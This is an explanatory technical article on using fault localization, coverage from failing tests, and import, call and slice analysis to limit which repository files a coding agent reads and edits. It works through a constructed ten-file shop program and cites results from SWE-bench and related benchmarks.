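# Using fault localization and dependency analysis to limit what a coding agent reads and changes in a repository

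## What a repository footprint is and how a limit on it is judged

Fault localization is the part of debugging in which a programmer or a program finds the code responsible for a failure. Dependency analysis traces which parts of a program rely on which others, such as when one file imports another or one function calls another. Both techniques are older than language models, and both are now used with coding agents, systems in which a language model finds and fixes bugs in a code base with little supervision. Such an agent can usually open every file in the project, although most fixes change only one or two. If localization could identify in advance the few files that a fix will involve, that list could both guide the agent and limit what it may read or change.

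Whether that works depends on what one means by a file that the fix "involves", and on how much harm a wrong list does.

### The task and its parts

A repository holds a software project's files and the history of their changes. A bug report is usually a few paragraphs describing a symptom, sometimes with an error message. The agent gets this report and a copy of the repository as it stood before the fix. A program called the scaffold gives the language model tools and runs it in a loop. The model requests an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result before the model picks the next one. The usual tools search the repository for a string, read all or part of a file, edit a file, and run commands such as the test suite. The recorded sequence of actions and results is the agent's trajectory. The agent finishes by submitting a patch, which lists the lines to remove and the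 lines to add.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the benchmark that much of this research uses. They collected about 93,000 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They split each into a test patch, which contains the changes to test files, and a reference patch, which contains the rest. The reference patch is the developers' own fix, and many papers call it the gold patch. They then ran the tests with and without the reference patch and dropped every task in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

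The agent sees neither the reference patch nor the new tests. Once it has finished, the benchmark applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if the patch passes the tests that reveal the issue and still passes the existing regression tests (*Kozuchi Agent*, 2026). In the original benchmark, a median of 51 further tests per task check that older behaviour still works. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. An agent can resolve a task by fixing the bug in a file that the developers did not change. Because the agent does not see the test that would expose the bug, a localization method that needs a failing test has to get one from somewhere else.

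The benchmark has several variants. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers selected for clear descriptions and reliable tests. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 longer tasks from 41 repositories, with fixes that often span several files. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reports that the public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks and that SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

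### Reading and changing

An agent's read footprint is the files and lines it opens during a task, and its edit footprint is the files it changes. A limit on edits does not restrict reads, so an agent that may change only two files but read everything can still read a password in a configuration file. A limit on reads still allows edits to other files, though the agent can hardly make sensible changes to files it may not read.

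Studies measure reading differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents explore repositories, counts views in an editor, commands that print a file, and the lines that a search returns with their line numbers. It discards any action that can't be tied to a particular file and range of lines. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 16,758 trajectories with reference patches, sorts each tool call into viewing, editing or neither. It takes edits from the agent's final patch, so it leaves out changes that the agent made and later undid. Neither paper counts a file as read merely because a test run executed its code. This matters for any limit, because a file that the agent doesn't need to read may still have to be on disk for the tests to run.

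Localization means finding the files, functions or lines that a fix must change or that its author must read. A localization method produces a candidate set, the files that the fix may involve. Usually the set is advice, and the agent starts with those files but can read or edit others when it needs to. When the set limits what the agent reads or edits, it is called a bound.

### Recall and precision

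Two fractions describe how good a candidate set is. Let C be the set, or the files that an agent actually opened, and let R be the relevant files. Then

recall = |C ∩ R| / |R|

precision = |C ∩ R| / |C|

where the bars count files and C ∩ R holds the files that are in both sets. Recall is the share of the relevant files that C contains. Precision is the share of C that is relevant. Kim and colleagues use these formulas, as does *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents retrieve code, and the score that Zhang and colleagues call HitFile is recall for files under another name. The formulas work equally well for functions or lines.

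Take a constructed example, a shop program with ten files:

| File | Files it imports |
|---|---|
| api | invoice, auth |
| auth | db, utils |
| db | utils |
| discount | rates |
| email | utils |
| invoice | tax, pricing, utils |
| pricing | discount, utils |
| rates | none |
| tax | rates |
| utils | none |

A bug report describes a wrong total on discounted invoices. The fault is in the file discount, and the developers' fix changes only that file. An agent opens eight of the ten files, including discount, and changes only discount. Discount is the only relevant file, so the agent's reading has a recall of 1/1 = 1 and a precision of 1/8 = 0.125. Its edit footprint has a recall and precision of 1.

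Selecting the whole repository always gives perfect recall, here with a precision of 0.1, so a recall figure means little without the size of the selected set. Someone who reasons that a wrong total must come from the addition could easily propose invoice, pricing and tax, a set that is modest in size but scores zero on both precision and recall.

Average recall can overstate how often a limit leaves the developers' fix possible. When a fix changes one file, recall is either 0 or 1. When it changes two and the candidate set contains only one of them, recall is 0.5, but an agent confined to that set cannot make the fix. A limit is therefore better judged by the share of tasks in which recall is exactly 1. Jimenez and colleagues reported that share alongside the average when they tested a text-search method on SWE-bench.

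### What each error costs

Wrongly leaving out a file can make the fix impossible. *ContextBench* traces one such failure, by the system Agentless, on a bug in the web framework Django. Agentless works in fixed stages, first picking files and then looking within them for the place to edit. It picked ten files, five of them from the directory that defines database models, because the issue mentioned models and a collision between table names. The error message came from model_checks.py, in the part of Django that validates a project's configuration. Agentless never retrieved that file, so its list had a recall of zero and in effect limited every later stage to the wrong files. The resulting patch changed how Django computes table names, whereas the developers had changed the check.

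Partial recall can also make a fix fail. In another Django case from the same paper, an agent had to correct time-zone handling for several database systems. Its string search led it to the MySQL code, and it fixed that but not the SQLite or Oracle code, even though it had reproduced the bug in SQLite.

Wrongly including a file does a different kind of harm. Part of it is the extra tokens, the units of text that providers use to measure a model's input and bill for it. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati, 2026) reports that in SWE-bench Verified, the full text of the files that the reference patch changes comes to about 12,000 tokens per task. Adding the files that import them, or that they import, brings the average to 18 files and about 96,000 tokens. In the worst case, the total reaches eight million tokens, far more than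 the model in the study could take in.

A larger footprint also increases exposure. Anything the agent can open may end up in the model's input, and the agent can break any file it can edit. In the shop program, fixing a discount doesn't require access to auth or db, where the passwords and customer records would be. Exposure has no natural unit, and benchmarks that consist mostly of public code are poorly suited to measuring it.

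Leaving out a necessary file is therefore worse than including unnecessary ones. A bound with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.125 is wasteful, but the agent can still do its job. If a bound has perfect precision but lacks one necessary file, the agent uses fewer tokens and fails the task. In Zhang and colleagues' repair experiments, too, missing code generally did more harm than surplus code.

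However, whether discount is necessary in the shop example depends on what one accepts as a fix. An agent without access to discount could correct the figure in pricing, just after the call to discount returns. The invoice total would be right and the hidden tests might well pass, but the fault would remain in discount.

### Which files count as relevant

The simplest choice for R is the set of files that the reference patch changes. Every SWE-bench task comes with such a patch, so a script can extract the list without human judgement. Kim and colleagues do this for both files and functions, and find an average of 1.4 files and 2.1 functions per task. They also tried a wider reference that includes code one call away from the changed functions, but it was nearly twelve times as large and made it harder to tell at which stage a failed agent had gone wrong. With the strict reference, low precision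 means only that the agent looked at more than the patch changed, and the extra code may still have been useful to it.

One objection to this measure is that it counts a valid fix somewhere else as a miss. Kim and colleagues looked at the 350 tasks that at least two models had solved. In all of them, the successful patches overlapped in the functions they changed, and in 93.7% they changed exactly the same functions. This partly answers the objection, but these are the easier tasks, as Kim and colleagues concede, and the comparison can't be made for tasks with fewer than two successful patches.

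The more serious objection is that an agent may need to read code that the fix does not change. Jimenez and colleagues already cautioned that the edited files alone may not contain everything needed to understand how the software will behave. In one failure reported in *ContextBench*, an agent working on Requests, a Python library for web requests, looked up two methods of a dictionary class but never its constructor. It then passed the constructor a kind of object that the constructor does not accept, and 26 tests failed. The developers' fix added one line and left the constructor alone, so a list of changed code would not have included the constructor. The needed context, meaning the code that one must read to write a correct fix, is usually larger than the code that the fix changes.

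In *ContextBench*, experienced developers mark the code that is enough to solve each issue and leave out the rest. They start from the reference patch and follow the calls, class definitions and data that the changed code depends on. The researchers then give a strong model only the marked code and count it as sufficient if at least one of five attempts produces a patch that passes the tests. If it is sufficient, a second annotator removes what looks redundant. If the model fails, two more annotators start afresh and all three agree on a version, so the final set includes some contexts that may never have passed the check. Annotation takes about 40 minutes per task. The benchmark covers 1,136 tasks and 4,548 files, or about four files per task, but the researchers chose tasks for difficulty and favoured patches that spread over many files, so this average should not be used as an estimate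 for an ordinary bug.

They also tested whether the marked context depends on which fix one starts from. On 82 tasks with more than one working patch, the contexts they derived from the different patches were 95% alike (the overlap divided by the union). But these patches were equivalent in meaning, and a fix of a different design could well need different code.

Zhang and colleagues derive the answer from agents' successful runs. They take tasks that strong agents have solved at least twice and keep the lines that the agents read in every successful run. If one run covered lines 40 to 80 of a file and another covered lines 60 to 100, they keep lines 60 to 80. They then use a language model to propose adding lines that the agents read in only some of the runs but that the issue seems to depend on. The researchers check the result by hand and call the final set of lines the core.

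This records what was enough in practice, but agents share habits, so code they all read out of habit can appear necessary. In one of the paper's cases, a bug in the machine-learning library scikit-learn made the product of two 32-bit integers overflow. The fix converts the numbers to a wider type in one function. The core consists of 21 lines around that function and five lines of a test file. An explorer that returns only the right source file gets a file recall of 0.5, though probably nobody needs the test file to write this fix. The same explorer would score 1 against the reference patch, which excludes test files by construction.

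The line counts also suggest that the core is loose. It averages 1,578 lines per task, while the annotated context in *ContextBench* works out to about 460, on tasks that its makers chose for being hard. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks cover different tasks, but people who have to justify each line evidently mark fewer lines than agents read in common. Zhang and colleagues describe their core as an approximation and accept that a valid solution might rest on other evidence. The core also does not cover tasks that agents cannot yet solve.

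The files in the reference patch are a fair test of a limit on edits, with some allowance for fixes in other files, but they are too lenient a test of a limit on reading. Suppose that in the shop program nobody can repair discount without seeing how rates stores its percentages. A bound that contains only discount then has a recall of 1 against the reference patch but 0.5 against the needed context, and only the second figure predicts how the agent will do.

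### How large repositories and fixes are

In Zhang and colleagues' dataset of 848 tasks from 203 repositories, the average repository has 759 non-test files and the largest has 7,649. The core averages 4.3 files and never exceeds 15. The reference patch changes 1.4 files on average and 66 at most. A typical fix therefore changes about one file in 500, and its author reads perhaps three times as many files as the fix changes. Changed files are not always a subset of needed ones. In the task where the developers changed 66 files, at least 51 of those files are outside the core, so the successful agents did not all read them.

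Jimenez and colleagues report 3,010 non-test files per repository, four times the figure in *SWE-Explore*. Their 12 projects are large, and the two papers probably counted different kinds of file, since the *SWE-Explore* figure is for source code. The curated benchmarks agree more closely on how many files a fix changes. The average is 1.7 in the original SWE-bench, with a maximum of 31, and 1.25 in SWE-bench Verified, with a maximum of 21, by Sepidband and colleagues' count.

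Tasks gathered by an automated pipeline vary more in how many files they change. In *SWE-rebench* (2025), the median task edits two files, but the mean is 3.46, a quarter of the tasks edit four or more, and one in twenty edits ten or more. Although one or two files is typical, a fixed limit of two would rule out the developers' own fix in at least a quarter of those tasks.

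## Narrowing the search with failing tests and stack traces

A failing test is a better basis for limiting what an agent reads and changes than a fixed number of files. It triggers the bug on demand, and a coverage tool can record which code it runs. Spectrum-based fault localization compares this record with those of passing tests and ranks code by how much more often the failing tests run it. The technique is much older than coding agents. Sepidband and colleagues recount that GenProg, an early system that repaired bugs by trying many small edits, used such a ranking to choose where to edit.

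### From coverage to a ranking

The procedure starts by running the test suite under a coverage tool, which records the units (lines, functions or files) that each test executes. For each unit, a script then counts the failing tests and the passing tests that ran it. The script uses a formula to turn the two counts into a suspiciousness score and ranks the units from highest score to lowest.

Three well-known formulas are Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar. Let F be the number of failing tests in the suite and P the number of passing tests. For a given unit, let f be the number of failing tests that run it and p the number of passing tests that run it. Then

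Tarantula = (f / F) / (f / F + p / P)

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

DStar = f² / (p + (F − f))

Tarantula compares the share of failing tests that run a unit of code with the share of passing tests that do. Ochiai's score is highest when every failing test runs the unit and no passing test does, and each additional passing test that runs it lowers the score by less than the one before. DStar raises the number of failing tests that ran the unit to an adjustable exponent, usually 2, then divides by the number of passing tests that ran it plus the number of failing tests that did not. A unit that no test runs scores zero by convention.

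Suppose the shop program from the previous section has three tests. A test of a discounted invoice fails, and it runs invoice, tax, pricing, discount, rates and utils. A test of a plain invoice passes, and it runs the same files except discount. A log-in test also passes, and it runs auth, db and utils. So F is 1 and P is 2.

| File | f | p | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
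| discount | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | infinite |
| invoice, tax, pricing, rates | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| utils | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| auth, db | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| api, email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The faulty file, discount, ranks first. These counts include only function bodies. In Python, importing a file executes its top-level lines, and pricing imports discount. If top-level lines were included, the plain-invoice test would also be counted as running discount, which would then tie with four other files.

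All three formulas rank the files in the same order here, as they always will when there is only one failing test. With F = 1, every unit that the failing test ran has f = 1, and all three scores fall as p rises. An agent working from one bug report will often have only one failing test, so the choice of formula will often make no difference to the ranking.

The ranking can also be wrong. Suppose discount is correct and pricing subtracts the discount twice. The bug appears only on discounted orders, and only those orders use the discount file, so the three tests give the same counts as before. Discount still scores 1.00 and pricing 0.71.

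### The coverage set as a bound

One way to get a candidate set is to keep the top few files of the ranking. A more cautious way is to ignore the passing tests and keep every file that the failing test ran. In the shop, this coverage set has six of the ten files. Its recall against the developers' fix is 1 and its precision is 1/6, or about 0.17. It still contains the fault if the fault is in pricing. It leaves out auth and db, so an agent confined to it could not open the passwords or customer records.

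This set works as a bound because rewriting the body of a function that a test never executes cannot change the test's result. A patch that makes the failing test pass must therefore alter something that the failing run used. This holds only if the test fails because of the bug and behaves the same way every time, and the recording captures everything the run used.

Even then, the guarantee covers only one of the changes in a fix. A fix may change three files when the failing test ran only one of them. In the Django time-zone bug described earlier, a test against SQLite would never run the Oracle code that needed the same correction.

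Recordings also have gaps. Coverage tools record code, so they leave out configuration and data files that the program reads. If the shop kept its tax rates in a spreadsheet and one of them was wrong, the coverage set would contain the code that reads the spreadsheet but not the spreadsheet. A count of function bodies also misses a wrong constant at the top of a file, because the constant takes effect when the program imports the file. Some test suites prepare a shared database once, before the first test, and the recording may assign that work to the wrong test or to none.

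Some bugs are caused by missing code. For example, a class for bulk orders may inherit its rounding rule from a general order class when it needs its own. The failing run executes the general rule, but the fix adds a method to the bulk-order file, where the run may not have executed any functions. Developers may also leave a faulty helper unchanged, switch its caller to a better helper elsewhere, and extend that helper to suit. The coverage set includes the caller but may not include the second helper.

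Recording a flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, may also miss the faulty code. The run the tool recorded may have taken a different path from the run that failed. If a test fails only because an earlier test left bad data behind, the faulty code ran during the earlier test.

*Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) gives a measure of how far real fixes extend beyond the code that a failing test runs. Agents were asked to write tests that reproduce reported issues, and the study measured the share of executable lines changed by the developers' fix that these tests ran. The best agent's tests ran 59% of those lines on average, even counting only tests that reproduced the issue correctly, though the lines include ones that the fix added. The share of files would be higher, since a file counts if the test runs just one function in it. A limit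 on lines or functions would still leave a large gap between the code the test runs and the code the fix changes.

### Stack traces

When a program stops with an error, it usually prints a stack trace, a list of the function calls that had started but not yet finished. Users often paste the trace into the bug report, so an agent can often read it without running the tests or building the project.

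A stack trace is also much narrower than a coverage set, because it omits every function that had already returned. If discount crashed in the shop program because rates had given it an empty value, the trace would list invoice, pricing and discount, but not rates, where the fault is. A stack trace therefore cannot bound the search, even for a deterministic program. A wrong total on an invoice produces no trace, or only one that ends at the failing check in a test.

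A stack trace can still be an excellent starting point. In the Django case where Agentless picked ten wrong files, a trace that ended where the error arose would have pointed to the right one.

### How well rankings work

For many years, researchers compared formulas mainly on artificial faults, small errors that they or their tools inserted into working programs. In *Evaluating and Improving Fault Localization*, Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) used six Java programs to test ten published claims that one technique beats another. On 2,995 artificial faults, seven claims held with statistical significance, though only three of the differences were more than negligible. On 310 real faults from the same programs, none of the ten held. This is roughly what one would expect if many of the real bugs have only one or two failing tests, because the formulas then have little room to differ.

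Rankings help locate real bugs, but they seldom put a faulty method first. *SieveFL* (Farzandway and Ghassemi, 2026) collects published results on 395 bugs from Defects4J, a set of real Java bugs with tests that expose them. Ochiai ranks a faulty method first for 80 of the bugs (20%) and in the top five for 196 (about half).

*Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) tested whether such a list helps people find faults. It had 34 programmers debug two Java programs, with or without a list of statements ranked by Tarantula. Only the stronger participants were faster with the list, and only on the easier task. Moving the faulty statement up the list in one program and down in the other made no significant difference. Participants jumped around the list instead of working down it, and often didn't recognise the faulty line when they saw it. These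 results weaken the case for using rankings as advice. They matter much less when a ranking is used to limit what an agent reads and changes, because then the fault only has to be in the selected set.

### When there is no failing test

Everything so far assumes a failing test, which an agent working from a bug report usually lacks. The project's existing tests generally pass despite the bug, and Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *IssueExec* that this leaves spectrum-based localization without the failing runs it needs. So the agent has to write a reproduction test first. Benchmarks count such a test as correct if it fails on the original code and passes after the developers' fix, a condition that *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) calls fail-to-pass.

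Current agents often fail to reproduce issues. Kusama and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,963 issues in eight programming languages and ran twelve combinations of agent and model on 340 of them. Seven of the twelve reproduced fewer than half of the issues. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, reproduced 65.3%, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra reproduced 56.5%. Claude Code with Opus 5 reproduced 82.5% of the Python issues but only 52.5% of those in C++ and 50% of those in Java, so results from Python benchmarks overstate how well agents do on projects in other languages.

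For localization, producing a test that fails for the right reason matters more than final success. Claude Code with Opus 5 produced at least one failing test for 89.1% of the issues, but a fail-to-pass test for only 79.4%. In roughly one of every nine tasks where the agent had a failing test, none of its tests failed for the right reason. For Codex with GPT-6 Astra, it was more than one in six. The agent cannot check this while it works, because the check requires the fix.

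What a wrong test does to the candidate set depends on where it goes wrong. In the shop program:

| Mistake in the reproduction test | Files that the test runs | Is discount among them? |
|---|---|---|
| It expects the wrong total | invoice, tax, pricing, discount, rates, utils | yes |
| It passes a malformed discount code, which pricing rejects | invoice, tax, pricing, rates, utils | no |
| It logs in first, but there is no test database | auth, db, utils | no |

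The first mistake doesn't harm the coverage set, though it may mislead the agent about what to fix. The second is the most dangerous because a list of five invoice-related files looks reasonable but has a recall of zero. The third also has a recall of zero, and using it to limit the agent would give access to exactly the files one would most want to keep off limits.

All of these mistakes occur in practice. In *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) examined 994 tests that two tools had written with two small OpenAI models, and classified the 435 that failed to reproduce their issue. The largest group, 120 tests, hit errors in the test environment before doing anything useful. Another 101 misused a library. One Django test, for example, crashed because it never created the table it needed. A further 65 ran without meeting the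 conditions that trigger the bug, and 35 supplied the wrong input. Only 84 had a wrong assertion or a wrongly formatted expected output, errors that probably leave the coverage set intact. Stronger models make fewer of these errors, so the proportions may well differ for a current frontier model.

Kusama and colleagues' coverage figures show the same problem overall. When Claude Code with Opus 5 failed to reproduce an issue, its tests ran 37% of the lines that the fix changed, compared with 59% when it succeeded. Failed reproductions therefore often reach some of the right code, but not reliably.

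If the candidate set is used as a limit, a wrong test is worse than no test, because a system without a test can fall back on a wider limit or none. This favours cautious tools such as AssertFlip, one of the two tools in Filippelli and colleagues' study. AssertFlip writes a test that passes on the faulty code, then inverts the test's final check. With GPT-5-mini, it produced 263 tests, of which 17% were wrong. The other tool, the general-purpose agent OpenHands, produced 464 tests with the same model, of which 39% were wrong. OpenHands produced more correct tests, about 282 against 218, but a limit based on its tests would be wrong more than twice as often.

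Later edits can also spoil a good test. In one of Kusama and colleagues' cases, an agent working on the web framework Express had a test that reproduced the failure, but rewrote it to satisfy the project's style checker. The new version no longer exercised the reported behaviour. A system that uses a test to limit what an agent reads or changes should therefore record coverage again after every change to that test.

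The agent also has to find and read the relevant code before it can write a reproduction test, because it needs to know how to call that code. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes a method that locates the bug and analyses its cause before planning the test. The test's coverage set can limit what the agent reads and edits afterwards, but the agent has already done much of its searching without that limit.

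### Using the tests that already pass

Liu and colleagues work around the missing test by using existing tests to find the code an issue refers to. Test names often share words with bug reports, whereas function names tend to describe technical roles. In their example, the issue is a request to support a "ServerlessV2" database, and the function to change is named for collecting keyword arguments. But an existing test that runs this function has both "serverless" and "cluster" in its name.

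In a study of 929 issues from 18 Python projects, the full test suites ran 97% of the files that the fixes changed but only 67% of the functions. The functions that the suites ran made up 58% of each repository on average. Limiting an agent to those functions would therefore exclude a third of the functions it needs to change, while ruling out less than half of the code. Limiting it to the files that the suites ran would exclude far fewer of the files it needs, but 97% is an average, and the share of issues with every changed file covered may be lower.

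Using only a few relevant tests gives a much smaller set. On 340 issues, Liu and colleagues picked the five tests whose text was most similar to the issue and kept only the code those tests ran. In 24% of the issues, the set left out at least one location that the fix changed, so an agent limited to that set could not have made all of the developers' changes. That rate looks too low given the previous result. If whole suites miss a third of the changed functions in an average issue, five tests from those suites cannot cover every changed location in three quarters of the same issues. The 340 issues are probably an easier selection, and the true failure rate is likely to be higher.

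The method works well as advice. IssueExec takes the 200 existing tests that share the most words with the issue, has a language model choose five, and shows the model which functions called which during those tests. The model marks suspicious functions, looks at the rest of their files, and ranks the candidates after reading the source code. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of the benchmark, the top-ranked function accounted for 41% of the changed functions on average with GPT-4o, compared with 29% for the best competing method. Replacing the localization stage of Agentless with IssueExec raised the number of resolved tasks from 96 to 113. These results come from 2024 models, and current agents may gain less.

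Two failures show that a trace can omit the function that needs to change. On one Django task, the five tests ran other methods of the right class but not the method that the fix changed. Restricting the agent to functions in the trace would have blocked that fix, while restricting it to files in the trace would have allowed it. On a task in Sphinx, a documentation generator, the tests did run the right function, but it was so deep in the chain of calls that the system dropped it when shortening the trace to fit the model's input.

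### Giving coverage to language models

The first agents for SWE-bench used spectrum-based fault localization as one hint among several. AutoCodeRover, which Zhang, Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, let the model search a project by class and method, and could add suspicious methods from spectrum-based localization when a test suite was available. In CodeR, one agent wrote reproduction tests, and the system added the resulting suspiciousness scores to a text-similarity score for each file. CodeR resolved 28.33% of SWE-bench Lite, according to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), but that total doesn't isolate the contribution of the suspiciousness scores.

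*SieveFL* gives a cleaner measurement because Farzandway and Ghassemi ran their system with and without its coverage filter. The system picks files by text similarity, then uses coverage to drop methods that the failing test hardly ran. A language model judges each remaining method separately and then ranks the suspects. The coverage filter removed 79% of the candidate methods for an average bug and halved the input tokens. On the 383 bugs that both versions completed, each version ranked the right method first in 43.1% of cases.

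But the filter sometimes discarded the fault. In 8.2% of 377 bugs, it removed at least one method that the developers had changed, and using coverage alone raised this to 19.4%. The scoring probably explains this apparent conflict with the argument that a failing test must run the faulty code. *SieveFL* scores a method by the share of its branches that ran, so a method without branches may get no credit for running. The tool's records also don't always distinguish methods that share a name, and some fixes may have changed methods that the failing test never ran. Keeping every method with at least one executed line would give a bound on where the fault can be, but the set would be larger.

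*SieveFL*, with a mid-sized open model, ranks a faulty method first for 165 of the 395 bugs, twice as many as plain counting with Ochiai. But it ranks one in the top five for 196 bugs, the same number as Ochiai. The model is much better at choosing the single most likely method, though a candidate set of five methods is no more likely to contain a faulty one than Ochiai's.

Other recent systems let the agent ask for a trace while it works. The tool in *Dynamic analysis enhances issue resolution* (2026) runs a script that the agent supplies and reports the sequence of function calls and returns, with less detail when the trace gets long. For Rust projects, *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a command that inserts recording code into functions the agent names, runs a test, reports the calls with their inputs and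 outputs, and then restores the source. A limit on edits would need an exception for such a command, because it has to edit files that the agent may not be allowed to change.

Coverage can't distinguish failing tests from passing ones when they run the same code and differ only in the values they compute. *SemLoc* (2026) has a language model state what should be true at particular points in the program, such as that a total is never negative, and turns these statements into checks that run with the tests. On 809 real bugs, violations of the checks separated failing from passing tests where coverage did not. SemLoc's first guesses were no more accurate than those of a language model given the same inputs, but the tests confirmed two thirds of them, and 93.6% of the confirmed guesses were right. The limit on what an agent reads and changes could therefore be tight where the tests confirm the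 location and looser where they do not.

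## Narrowing the search with imports, calls and data flow

A program can extract the dependencies between parts of a project from its source code without running it. That helps when a bug report comes without a failing test, or when the project is hard to build. The dependencies form a graph, and one gets a candidate set by picking a starting point and a direction, then expanding hop by hop until some limit.

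### Import graphs

An import graph has files as nodes and an edge wherever one file imports another. To build one for a Python project, a script parses every file and collects the import statements. It matches each imported name to a file in the repository, allowing for relative paths and aliases, and discards names from outside libraries. The table of files and imports in the shop program is already an import graph with 13 edges.

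The bug report describes a wrong total on discounted invoices, so an agent would sensibly start at invoice. The fault is in discount, two hops away. Following imports one hop in both directions adds the three files that invoice imports (tax, pricing and utils) and the one file that imports invoice (api), but not discount. A second hop reaches discount, along with every other file. Five files import utils, so a search that reaches utils and then moves to the files that import it picks up auth, db and email, which have nothing to do with invoice totals.

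Most projects have files like utils, for logging, settings or string handling. Two files that share a logger are two hops apart, the same distance as invoice and discount, though the shared logger says almost nothing about whether a bug in one involves the other. The rule for expanding therefore matters more than the number of hops:

| Rule for expanding from invoice | Files | Contains discount? | Contains auth or db? |
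|---|---|---|---|
| One hop, both directions | 5 | no | no |
| Two hops, both directions | 10 | yes | both |
| Two hops, both directions, never continuing past utils | 8 | yes | auth |
| Any number of hops, following imports forward only | 6 | yes | no |
| Any number of hops, forward only or backward only, never switching | 7 | yes | no |

If the search keeps utils in the set but doesn't expand from it, db and email drop out. The file auth stays because api imports it. A script can find hubs by counting how many files import each file, though any threshold for calling a file a hub is arbitrary.

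Following imports forward works better here. An import leads from a file to code it relies on, so if invoice produces a wrong total, the cause is probably in invoice or in something it imports, directly or indirectly. This search finds the same six files that the failing test ran, without needing a test. It fails when it starts in a file that the faulty code imports. For example, if pricing subtracts a correct discount twice and the agent starts at discount, following imports forward finds only discount and rates, and misses pricing.

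The last rule in the table covers both cases. It takes everything that invoice relies on and everything that relies on invoice, but never changes direction along a path. It still leaves out auth and db, and starting from discount, it would find the fault in pricing. But suppose api creates a discount object and passes it to invoice, so that invoice uses the object without importing its file. If pricing no longer imports discount either, the rule can't reach discount from invoice, because every remaining path changes direction. For example, one path goes up to api and back down, and another goes down through tax to rates and back up.

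A random walk with restart gives each file a score instead of using a fixed number of hops. The walker starts at invoice. At each step, it returns to invoice with a fixed probability and otherwise moves to a random neighbouring file. A file's score is the share of time the walker spends there. Hubs matter less because a walker leaving utils chooses among five neighbours, so each gets only a fifth of those moves.

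In the shop, a walker that ignores the direction of imports and restarts with probability one half spends 56% of its time in invoice, 10% in utils and 9% in pricing. Discount gets 2% and ranks eighth of ten, behind auth. Dividing each score by the file's number of neighbours moves utils from second place to fifth but leaves discount eighth. The method keeps a hub from adding too many files to the candidate set, but it still gives higher scores to files near the start, and here the fault isn't in one of the nearest files.

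### Call graphs

An import graph is crude because it treats each file as one unit. Kim and colleagues found that the files changed by reference patches contain 102 functions on average. A call graph has functions as nodes and an edge wherever one function may call another, so it can be used to separate the few relevant functions from the rest of the file.

To build a call graph, a script finds every call in every function and works out which function each call could reach. A call such as pricing.total(order) is easy to resolve if pricing is an imported file. A call such as rule.apply(order) is harder because of dynamic dispatch, which means that the function that runs depends on what kind of object rule holds at that moment. In Java, a simple technique called class hierarchy analysis looks at the declared type of rule and adds an edge to every version of apply in that class and its subclasses.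 If the shop had twelve kinds of discount rule, the call would get twelve edges, though any one order might use only one of them. More precise techniques track which objects can reach the variable and drop the edges that seem impossible.

Python code often declares no types, which leaves a graph builder with less information. Seddik, Seddik and colleagues (2026) present *ARISE*, a set of graph tools for coding agents that resolves only direct calls and calls of the form module.function(). They deliberately leave out dynamic dispatch because, they argue, a false edge misleads an agent and does more harm than a missing one. This is reasonable for a tool that gives advice, but if the same graph limited which files the agent may open, a missing edge would do more harm than a false one.

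ARISE also uses distance as one factor in ranking code. Each piece of code's score is the sum of its textual relevance to the issue, half its proximity (the inverse of its hop distance from the nearest starting point), and 1.5 if it belongs to a program slice the agent has requested. Code one hop away therefore gets a third of the bonus for slice membership, and more distant code gets less. ARISE then selects code from the highest score down, up to a limit of 8,000 tokens.

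### Program slices

Program slicing can narrow the search to individual statements. Binkley and Gallagher define a slice by a statement and a variable, together called the criterion. The backward slice contains the statements that can affect the variable at that point, and the forward slice contains those that the variable can then affect.

Suppose the function in invoice that computes the total looks like this:

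```
1  subtotal = sum_lines(order)
2  off = 0
3  if order.code:
4      off = pricing.reduction(order.code, subtotal)
5  tax_due = tax.amount(subtotal)
6  total = subtotal - off
7  utils.log(order.id)
8  return total + tax_due
```

A slicer draws two kinds of edge between these statements. A data dependence links a statement that uses a value to the statements that may have assigned it, so line 6 depends on lines 1, 2 and 4. A control dependence links a statement to the condition that determines whether it runs, so line 4 depends on line 3. To take the backward slice from total at line 8, the slicer follows these edges back until it finds no new statements. It finds lines 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and leaves out the tax and the logging.

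If the slicer also follows the call on line 4, it continues into pricing, discount and rates, giving a candidate set of four files, assuming utils plays no part in computing the reduction. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.25, better than the 0.17 from following imports. The result depends on choosing the right variable. A slice from the figure that line 8 returns, which is the one a customer sees, also includes tax.

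This is a static slice, because it allows for any input. A dynamic slice uses the dependences from one recorded run and is usually smaller, but it can miss a fault that stopped a statement from running. Suppose the condition on line 3 is wrong and rejects a valid code. Line 4 then never runs, `off` keeps the value from line 2, and the dynamic slice from `total` contains only lines 1, 2 and 6, so it misses the fault on line 3.

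Tools for agents simplify data-flow analysis. ARISE, for example, links each use of a variable to the last assignment before it in the source, and does not trace values across function boundaries. In the example, it would connect line 6 to the conditional assignment but not to line 2, although line 2 supplies the value for every order without a code. It also would not reach pricing, so the slice alone could not lead to discount.

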